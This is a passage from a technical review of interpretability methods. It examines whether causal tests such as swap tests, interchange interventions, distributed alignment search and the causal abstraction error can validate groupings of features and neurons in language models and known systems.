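| Human grouping (about 22 features in 5 groups) | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 21 | 0.073 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 100 | 0.146 |
| 200 most influential | 1 of 49 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human grouping with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

Using the 100 most influential features as a control addresses the weakness in the earlier controls, at least for this one target. This set is the same size as the automatic grouping and has twice its influence, but it redirects only six states. The labelled groups must therefore have some advantage beyond size and influence.

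Part of that advantage comes from labels letting a researcher choose which concept to amplify. In an earlier version of the experiment, the influential features kept their labels from the automatic grouping and went through the same search over combinations. The top 21 redirected 63 percent of the states, and the top 200 redirected 82 percent. Birardi and Paulo discarded this version as unfair because most of the successes came from the borrowed labels rather than the ranking by influence. The result still suggests that sorting features by concept matters more than getting each group's members exactly right. The effect may be unusually large for Dallas, though, since about 90 percent of the top 21 features also belong to the automatic groups.

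Shuffling the labels gives some support for this, since the same search over the same 22 features then redirected no states. But shuffling also changed which features the search could select, and the selected ones had less than a third of the influence of those in the original human groups, so some of the failures may be due to weaker features rather than wrong labels.

The difference between 40 and 38 states is too small to favour either grouping. The two aren't fully interchangeable, since only the human groups worked for Missouri and North Dakota, and only the automatic ones worked for Colorado. The human groups worked with far fewer features amplified, about four at a time, and typically at half the strength. Because such different sets succeeded almost equally often, this test can't determine how large the Texas group should be.

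### Boundaries, members and links

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that many labelled groups contain features that are relevant to the answer and specific to the named concept. Grouping features involves further claims, and swap tests are much less sensitive to whether those are true.

Moving the boundary between two groups often does not change the result. The best fixed choice for U.S. states amplifies the state and capital groups together, so if a researcher moved half of the "Texas" features into the "Austin" group, the intervention would involve the same features and have the same success rate. Amplifying only the state's groups would give a different result, but there is no predicted success rate to compare it with. In the published tests, amplifying only the state's groups succeeds on 24.1 percent of pairs, and amplifying only the capital's groups succeeds on 19.8 percent.

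The tests also don't show that the members of a group are equivalent. A swap multiplies every member's contribution by the same factor, so it can succeed even if one feature produces nearly all of the effect. In a swap from Alibaba to Facebook, all 67 features produced "Mark Zuckerberg", but the ten most influential alone failed at every strength tested. The human Dallas groups, by contrast, usually needed only a few features. A researcher has to test many subsets of a group to learn which members matter.

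Researchers have done little to test the features outside the groups. More than half of the features in the Dallas graph are unmapped, and a successful swap leaves them as they are. They could be irrelevant, or they could perform a step that both prompts require, such as detecting that the question asks for a capital. Replacing their activations with those from unrelated prompts, as in causal scrubbing, would help distinguish these possibilities.

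Swap tests score only the model's answer. They don't measure whether changing one group changes another, which Lindsey and colleagues did measure for Dallas and Texas. If the diagram's chain from city to state to capital is right, changing the city should be enough to change the capital. Yet amplifying the new city's features alone worked on only 8.3 percent of the U.S. pairs. The chain could still be right, because strength 20 may have been too high, or attention may have continued to carry information from the original city. A more direct test would set the city group to its activations from the other prompt, then check whether the state group takes its values from that prompt too.

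## Can a wrong or non-unique grouping pass a causal test?

The human and automatic groupings of the Dallas graph are very different, yet they did almost equally well on the same swap test. This matters little if both describe the same computation at different levels of detail. Researchers have also found more serious cases, in which groupings that contradict each other both pass, or a group passes without doing what its label suggests.

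### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which means the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the two results. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These methods have different intermediate variables, so they would lead to different diagrams.

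Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. They first looked for circuits that give the right output when run alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose activations could be mapped to the values of the algorithms' intermediate variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

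The second search is closer to grouping features, because every match consists of groups and value maps that pass a standard causal test. Even a perfect score didn't show which of the two algorithms the network used or which neurons carried it out.

The test may have been too easy, because this network has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, and a wrong match has few chances to fail. A language model has far more possible inputs, but it also has many more possible groups. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. But training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. They had expected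 this, because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

Another example comes from a language model, where the task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits that both do this with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1 percent of their combined contents.

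Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept several explanations, but someone who wants to know whether the model represents Texas on its way to "Austin" needs to rule out diagrams that omit Texas.

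### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an experiment on Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The model normally answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" fell to 24 percent, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 91 percent.

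This shows that the group matters, but perhaps four of the neurons would have been enough, or four completely different ones. Ömer Tekin Yavuz investigated this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so it is possible to test them all.

The first experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected neurons by how much setting them to zero hurt the model, and measured the margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group also passed other checks. Each subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its members' effects, and zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions.

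Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals. The margin barely changed, because these neurons have nearly the same activations on every question. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Zeroing such a neuron therefore changes its activation about 21 times as much as swapping in a value from another question. If effects are proportional to these changes, and zeroing removes 27 percent of the margin, a swap should remove at most about 1 percent. The group contributes something the model needs for all of these questions, but there is no sign that it carries information about Paris or Stockholm.

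A random control can't show whether a group's effect depends on the content of the question. It shows only that the group's neurons matter more than others, which is true of any neurons that supply a large constant. A content-matched control replaces the same neurons' activations with realistic ones from an input with different content. If the answer doesn't change, the group's effect doesn't depend on the question's content.

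### Different neurons with the same effect

The second experiment used questions that need an intermediate step. To identify who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they have on a simpler question that asks only for the main character. The answer "flips" if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

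| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the full group | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped by two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Here the content-matched control gave a mixed result. Activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85 to 92 percent, depending on the model. Activations from the matching simpler question lowered it by 152 to 189 percent, enough to reverse the preference. So roughly half the effect may be general disruption, and the rest seems to depend on the right intermediate answer.

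The last row of the table shows that many of these groups are not uniquely responsible for the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they aren't real units. Suppose patching any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by a quarter of its original size, and these effects add up. Patching any five then flips the answer, so many pairs of subsets that flip it have no neuron in common. Yet later layers respond only to the total, as we would expect if the 12 neurons were a single unit. If each neuron instead lowers the margin by an eighth, it takes nine to flip the answer, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons play the same role in both cases, and only the size of their effect relative to the margin differs.

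Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets flipped the answer on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but on only 4 of the 13 questions with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive. Adding up the effects of single neurons also predicted the effects of subsets quite well, although the real effects were usually about a fifth smaller than the sum. Finding a group that flips an answer therefore doesn't show that exactly these neurons are necessary, but the group could still be part of a real unit.

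### When the map does the computing

A group can also pass a causal test because of how the researcher sets up the test, particularly when the method learns which part of a model's activity to swap. These methods use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps one or more of these numbers, then converts the list back into activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), training adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects that a simple causal model predicts.

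If the map can be any reversible function, passing this test means almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will then align any network with any algorithm that solves the same task, under a few conditions. One condition is that every input leaves a different state in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input from the state and calculate the algorithm's variable for itself. Another is that, in every layer, some state produces each possible output. After a swap, the map can pick a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map does the work, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce the outputs. (The theorem also requires that the network's layers can match the order of the algorithm's steps.)

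They tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task with Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable represented the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. On a small network for comparing two pairs of objects, accuracy exceeded 80 percent before any training.

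A fixed group of features gives the researcher much less freedom than a flexible map does. Sutter and colleagues also tried leaving the neurons unchanged and only choosing which ones to swap, adding neurons step by step to fit the algorithm as well as possible. Even with this search, accuracy on the task with pairs was generally lower than with their other methods, including flexible maps. The theorem therefore doesn't directly undermine supernodes, as long as their value maps discard some detail.

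### A dormant pathway

Allowing only simple linear maps avoids that theorem but not every spurious result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how even a single learned direction can mislead. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and simply copies its input, x:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

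Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the state from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that to each neuron, raising h₁ from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5. In this test, the direction appears to carry the input to the output, although neither of its neurons does so on a normal run.

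Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on the task with Mary and John. Patching this direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. They took this as evidence of an "interpretability illusion".

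Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the last test also rejects correct directions, because a real variable can vary partly along directions that later layers ignore. In the network with three neurons, h₃ carries the input, but if we remove the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also noted that the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they would call a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer in such tasks, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

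The objection to the test seems right, but it doesn't explain why one direction has a much larger effect than the layer that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If one direction in GPT-2 contributes 46.7 percent and the whole layer −8 percent, the rest of the layer must contribute about −55 percent. The learned direction has a large effect only because the patch separates it from activity that normally cancels that effect.

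Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. For a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. In their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the real change in input.

The comparison also applies to groups of features. A "say Austin" group that leaves out the late feature opposing it might have a larger effect than all the features in its layer together. This wouldn't make the group a cleaner unit, because its effect would be that large only without the features that normally counteract it.

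### Parasite features

In the network with three neurons, h₂ is never active on a normal input. A related problem can arise when a map joins two directions that the model normally uses for unrelated purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which one direction only detects a property and the other only steers the output.

They give a grammatical example. A language model chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Its activations also distinguish "man" from "woman", but this shouldn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". A linear map can nevertheless connect the two, because a swap has the form

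new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

The expression in square brackets measures how much the source and base states differ along a direction r, and the swap changes the base state along a direction w. In an ordinary swap along a single direction, r and w are the same. More flexible linear maps allow them to differ, so r can measure gender while w mostly changes grammatical number. Swapping in "woman" then makes "are" the more likely prediction.

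They prove that a suitable map exists if the detecting direction separates the two kinds of input well enough and the steering direction reliably controls the output. The inputs of each kind must also be close together along the detecting direction. Otherwise, swapping one man for another might change the verb too. They prove a similar result for rotations, a more restricted kind of map, under stricter conditions.

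To test this in practice, they trained a map on Pythia-1B to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so the model has no such rule. The map used only two dimensions in which r and w could differ, yet it had strong effects across the layers. In layer 4, where it worked best, the prompts separated by gender along one line, but moving them along a perpendicular line changed the verb. When they trained the same kind of map on real singular and plural subjects, the prompts already lay in the region that matched their verb.

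The addition experiment is more worrying, because researchers had expected to find the variable. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1 percent of two-digit sums right, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, changing this variable for 27 + 64 should turn the answer from 91 into 81. Rotations hadn't revealed such a variable, but the more flexible map apparently did.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that this map had found. Accuracy on the sums fell only to 98.8 percent, compared with about 99.1 percent after removing two random dimensions. The dimensions could still help the model add, since the drop was slightly larger than with random removal and other parts of the model might have compensated.

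Their other check is more convincing. They trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9, and every version succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time. The model presumably doesn't add 7 when it carries the one. Since the method can make a carry seem to add any of these numbers, its success with 10 is little evidence for a carry variable. The model could still represent the carry in some way that linear maps can't find.

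### Merging a detecting feature with a steering feature

Swapping a fixed group avoids the mixing of two directions that occurs in a parasite feature. Each feature receives its own activation from the other prompt, so a change in the detecting feature can't alter the steering feature. But researchers often amplify groups instead of swapping their activations, and they may name a group after the texts that activate some of its members. Doing both can produce a similar mistake.

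Suppose an invented model chooses between "Austin" and "Sacramento" with the formula

margin = 2t + 4s − 8

and answers "Austin" if the margin is positive. The feature t represents Texas. The feature s promotes "Austin", but it responds to mentions of live music and has a low constant activation on other text. A third feature, d, is active on text about Texas, but nothing on these prompts uses it.

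| Prompt | t | d | s | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Austin |
| Oakland | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | Sacramento |

An annotator merges d and s into a group called "Texas" and leaves t out. The name fits the passages that activate d and the word that s promotes, but the group contains nothing that tells the model which state the prompt is about. We can try several interventions on the Oakland prompt, where t remains 0:

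| Intervention | d | s | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set both features to five times their Dallas activations | 20 | 5 | 12 | Austin |
| Patch along the direction halfway between d and s | 2 | 3 | 4 | Austin |
| Set both features to their Dallas activations | 4 | 1 | −4 | Sacramento |
| Set only d to five times its Dallas activation | 20 | 1 | −4 | Sacramento |
| Set only s to five times its Dallas activation | 0 | 5 | 12 | Austin |

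The first row resembles a swap test, and the wrong group passes. The group would probably pass a random control too, since few other features promote "Austin". The second row shows that a learned direction can also make d and s look like one variable. An ordinary interchange intervention exposes the mistake, because giving the group its real Dallas activations has no effect. Changing the features separately then shows that d contributes nothing.

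Setting the group to zero on the Dallas prompt would also be misleading. It lowers the margin from 4 to 0, which looks like strong evidence that the group matters. But s has the same activation on both prompts, so replacing the group's activations with those from the Oakland prompt leaves the margin at 4. Yavuz found the same problem with the questions about capitals.

An interchange intervention can also fail for a group that is correct but incomplete. If the model had ten Texas features with equal effects and the group contained only two of them, swapping the group would probably leave the answer unchanged, but the margin would still move about a fifth of the way. Here it doesn't move at all. So it is better to report how much the margin changed than only whether the answer changed.

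Separate interventions can't help if a single feature combines the two roles. A dictionary's training sets the direction a feature reads and the direction it writes separately, so they can differ. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder might combine a detecting direction and a steering direction in this way. DAS is probably more prone to the problem because, unlike a dictionary, it is trained to produce the desired change in the output.

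### Activity outside the normal range

Strong amplification may also make the model behave in ways it never does on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions produce unnatural activations. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, the unnatural activations trigger hidden pathways that produce the expected answer by a different mechanism. The paper offers no general way to tell these cases apart.

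In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested possible solutions by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all their normal prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how unusual the changed activations were did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that depended on the hidden pathways.

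Testing later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron on normal runs that gave the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the preference for the new answer disappeared. This test usually caught pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

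In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in this way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of learned intervention, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the direction that normally controls the answer. Birardi and Paulo amplified groups of dictionary features to 20 times their normal contribution, which Liu and Chen didn't test. Unusual activity may well be more common at that strength, so the same check would be worth running on successful swaps.

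### Restricting the test, changing the inputs and separating the members

Researchers often respond to these problems by restricting the maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think that the model represents the variable linearly. The addition experiment shows that linear maps can still be too flexible, so rotations may be safer. But a restricted map can miss real variables that the model represents in a more complicated way.

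For groups of features, the equivalent is to fix the members, the value map and the intervention strength in advance. Birardi and Paulo searched over combinations and strengths. Their search had far less freedom than a flexible map, but it also gave a wrong group more chances to succeed.

Testing on new inputs is another precaution. In experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the complicated maps failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the training examples.

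However, new examples of the same kind don't expose every spurious result. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used short reviews that called something, say, "excellent and pleasant". They trained a map to make Llama judge entertainment reviews as positive and food reviews as negative, regardless of the adjectives. On reviews with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swapping the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Yavuz's group of nearly constant neurons also worked on new questions, because it did the same thing on all of them.

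Changing the question is a stricter test than changing the examples. Suppose we amplify the invented "Texas" group while asking for the largest city in the state that contains Oakland. A group that really represented Texas should make the model more likely to say "Houston", whereas the feature s would still promote "Austin". Méloux and colleagues found that networks with several tasks had fewer valid explanations, which offers some support for this approach.

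The remaining reply is to intervene on members separately. Testing every subset is practical for 12 neurons but not for the 67 features in Birardi and Paulo's swap from Alibaba to Facebook, which have more than 10²⁰ subsets. Testing each feature alone and then a random sample of subsets may often be enough. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the sum of the single effects accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the variation among subsets, and few pairs of neurons interacted strongly. But Yavuz selected neurons partly for their individual effects, so groups that work only in combination were less likely to appear.

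A feature with no effect on its own may still belong to the group. Later layers might respond only when two features are active together, or another feature might compensate when one changes. A researcher should also test the feature while the other members are active, and remove it only if it still has no effect.

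## How do the criteria perform when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows how Claude or Gemma actually works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, so when a grouping of their features passes a test, the grouping may be right or the test may be too easy. One way to find out which is to try the tests on systems whose workings people already understand.

### A chip studied like a brain

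Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started three video games. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. A good method should recover some of that organisation.

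Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for another 186 it stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program might use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some are "Donkey Kong transistors" specialised for that game.

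Grouping the transistors worked somewhat better. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region by their wiring and found groups with recognisable functions, such as storing a bit. But the groups fell far short of explaining how the chip executes an instruction.

This study tested a chip rather than a neural network, and it removed single parts rather than groups. Jonas and Kording also think they would have learned more from removing parts if the chip had repeated one operation throughout. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this condition by using a narrow family of prompts.

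### Removing clusters of neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested groups of neurons in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge, and used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into 12 groups. Their score adds up the share of each group's edge strength that leads outside the group. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the clustering. In the large classifiers they tested, the groups were reliably more separate than in 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

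Smaller networks gave mixed results. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 shuffled copies of itself. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than every one of their copies, but this was true of only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The paper still calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

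One of Filan and colleagues' experiments had a partly known answer. They trained networks to add two digits shown side by side and output only the last digit of the sum, so it would make sense for the networks to process the two halves of the image separately. These networks' groups were more separate than those of networks trained on two images of the same digit, but only relative to shuffled copies, not in absolute terms. This is only weak evidence that the groups matched how the networks divided the computation.

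These scores depend only on weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, added a removal test. They removed the members of a cluster within one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They did this for all 20 combinations of five kinds of network and four ways of clustering.

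Unusually many clusters ranked among the most damaging to remove. A statistic that should be about 0.98 by chance ranged from 1.10 to 2.54. But clusters did more damage on average than random groups in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Apparently a few clusters mattered a great deal, while many hardly mattered. Removing a cluster also didn't usually hurt particular image classes more than removing random neurons did, so the test revealed little about what the important clusters do. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to choose clusters for closer study.

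### Ten systems with accepted descriptions

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a benchmark from systems that already have an accepted simple description:

| System | Detailed model | Accepted description |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 moving particles | A gas law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations |
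| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | The heat equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | A vibrating lattice | The heat equation |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism |
| Compiled transformer | The network's internal states | A program that ranks tokens |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Gene activity in six cells | One on-or-off rule |
| Logic circuit | Single wires | Addition of two-bit numbers |
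| Transistor circuit | Voltages | Logic gates |
| MOS 6502 | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions |

The transformer comes from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into network weights, so its algorithm is known exactly, unlike that of a trained model.

Each system also has deliberately broken versions. For the logic circuit, one wrong description replaces "exclusive or" with "or". Another gets an intermediate carry wrong but corrects for it later, so the final sum is right. In a third version, the description is correct but noise disturbs the wires.

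Méloux and colleagues applied more than 30 metrics to these pairs. Observational metrics compare the two models' outputs. Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic and representational metrics test, for instance, whether the description's variables can be read from the system's internal states. Causal metrics use interventions inside both models.

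The benchmark included no cluster-validity index. It used the BIC, but only to penalize complicated descriptions, not to choose the number of groups. It also included no label-recognition score and no test of stability under resampling. It therefore provides no direct evidence about three of the four kinds of support people offer for a grouping of features.

Ideally, a metric should give a correct description an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to correct descriptions, though at least one of these, which compares how sensitive the outputs are to each input, had too few samples for a fair test. Other metrics missed many broken descriptions. Only some causal metrics reliably separated correct descriptions from broken ones.

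### The causal abstraction error

The new metric in the benchmark is the causal abstraction error (CAE). It turns the definition of constructive abstraction, in which intervening and then summarising must match summarising and then intervening, into a score. With L for the detailed model, H for the simple one and τ for the value maps:

CAE = average of D(H after intervention τ(i), τ(L after intervention i))

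D measures how far apart the two results are, and the average is over randomly chosen interventions i. A researcher can choose a state of the detailed model and summarise it, or choose values for the simple model's variables and then pick a random detailed state that has those values.

The second way of choosing can catch mistakes that interchange interventions miss. In the earlier example with y = 3a + b, the sum a + b passed every swap between inputs because a was always three times b. CAE could expose the mistake by setting the sum to 4 and picking the state (1, 3).

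Like causal scrubbing, CAE tests the unmapped variables. In some interventions, it overwrites them with random values in the detailed model and leaves the simple model unchanged. Any change in the summarised result adds to the error.

### Six planted errors

To see which mistakes each metric can detect, Méloux and colleagues planted six errors in small models. This table shows whether three causal metrics gave significantly different scores to the correct and broken versions:

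| Planted error | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without the unmapped test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An unmapped variable changes the output | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Two unmapped variables form a backup path | No | No | Yes |
| 3. An intermediate value is wrong, but a later rule corrects it | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The description includes a step that has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
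| 5. The rule is wrong for a state that never normally occurs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The description omits the effect of a step | No | Yes | Yes |

These results overstate how well CAE performs, because the planted errors violate the definition it measures. They may also understate how well the non-causal metrics would perform on other errors, because most of the planted ones leave ordinary outputs unchanged. The comparison among the three causal metrics is more informative.

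In the third case, the detailed model computes m = 2x and then outputs m + 3. The wrong description computes m = 3x and then outputs 2m/3 + 3. If we copy m from an input with x = 5, both models output 13, so comparing outputs after interchange interventions cannot reveal the mistake. CAE finds it by comparing the intermediate values, 10 and 15. Missing this mistake may matter little for a diagram of supernodes, since such diagrams rarely specify what value a group should have.

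The sixth result is harder to explain, because an interchange intervention should have caught the error. The real output depends on m, but the description computes it from x alone, so copying m from another input should change the real output and leave the description's output the same. The metric may have missed this because of how the benchmark implements it. In the fifth result, the metric caught an error it would normally miss, since interchange interventions usually copy only states that some input produces. This is possibly because every metric used the same sampler as CAE, which can set intermediate variables directly.

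### Errors hidden in what the description omits

The first two errors matter most for attribution graphs, where groupings often leave out a large share of the features. In the second, the correct description is that x sets m and m sets the output y. The broken system computes

y = m or (a exclusive-or b)

where a and b are unmapped. This backup path is silent unless something disturbs a and b independently. A test that changes only x and m will never activate it, however many interventions it uses. Setting both a and b to zero would miss it too. Random values reveal it, because a and b then differ about half the time, and y becomes 1 even when m is 0.

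Most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped variables, so the evidence for this part of CAE comes mainly from the first two planted errors.

The test is also stricter than constructive abstraction, which lets a simple model omit variables that only pass a signal along. The wires inside the logic circuit's gates are such variables. Disturbing them would change the sum even though the description is right, so Méloux and colleagues list them as internal and exempt them. Nobody has such a list for the Dallas graph. If randomising its unmapped features changed the answer, the diagram might wrongly omit an outside influence, or those features might only carry the signal from "Texas" to "say Austin". It would take more interventions to tell which.

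### How many interventions are enough?

In most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough for CAE to distinguish the correct and broken versions almost every time. The gas system needed more interventions because its measurements are noisy.

Errors that appear only on rare inputs take longer to find. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, so that 4, 1, 5 gives the ranks 1, 0, 2. They then tested a description of these transformers that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of ℓ different tokens. Detecting the error 95 percent of the time took roughly 2.5ℓ interventions.

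This is encouraging for large models, since the number of prompts needed to find an error depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network. But rare errors can still take many prompts to find. If a diagram were wrong on 1 prompt in 100, a researcher would need about 300 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. The researcher would also have only one score, with no score from a correct diagram to compare it with.

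The gas example also shows why the choice of conditions matters. At low density, the ideal gas law has an error of 0.023 and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles, has an error of 0.014, and both count as correct. As density rises, the ideal gas law fails first, and eventually both fail. Similarly, two rival diagrams of a language model could both pass until someone tests them on prompts on which they differ.

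### Judging a map and finding one

CAE scores a grouping together with its value maps and simple model, but someone has to propose all three first. An elaborate enough map can still pass, like the maps flexible enough to align almost any network with almost any algorithm. Méloux and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring that groups not overlap, but acknowledge that it remains.

The benchmark also contains few wrong groupings, because nearly all its broken versions change the rules of one model or add noise. The exception is the fly embryo, where a signal from one cell affects its two neighbours. The correct map groups those neighbours together, while the broken one groups two more distant cells. CAE passed this test, but these cells aren't near-duplicates like the Texas features, and no broken version moves a single member from one group to another.

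Even the processor provides little help here. The benchmark compares the same registers and flags at every level, so it doesn't test which transistors belong together and still leaves out the organisation that Jonas and Kording failed to recover.

### The right direction in a feature that never activates

In a smaller study, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested the features themselves against a known answer. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 inputs into 8 activations and then reconstruct the inputs. Because few inputs were present at once, the network could represent 22 of them well, each with its own direction. Bal then trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations, one good and one deliberately poor.

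An input counted as recovered if the direction of some dictionary feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the input's true direction, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each input alone 500 times and checked whether the matching feature became active:

| Dictionary | Inputs recovered | Recovered, but the feature never activates |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 |

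The five failures were not borderline matches. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998. (The paper's headline figure, that up to 77 percent of recovered features have no effect, is misleading. It comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched features never activated, but only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold.)

All five failures have the same cause. The network had placed two inputs in almost exactly opposite directions, and the dictionary used one feature for both. That feature could not be negative, so it was active for one input and stayed at zero for the other.

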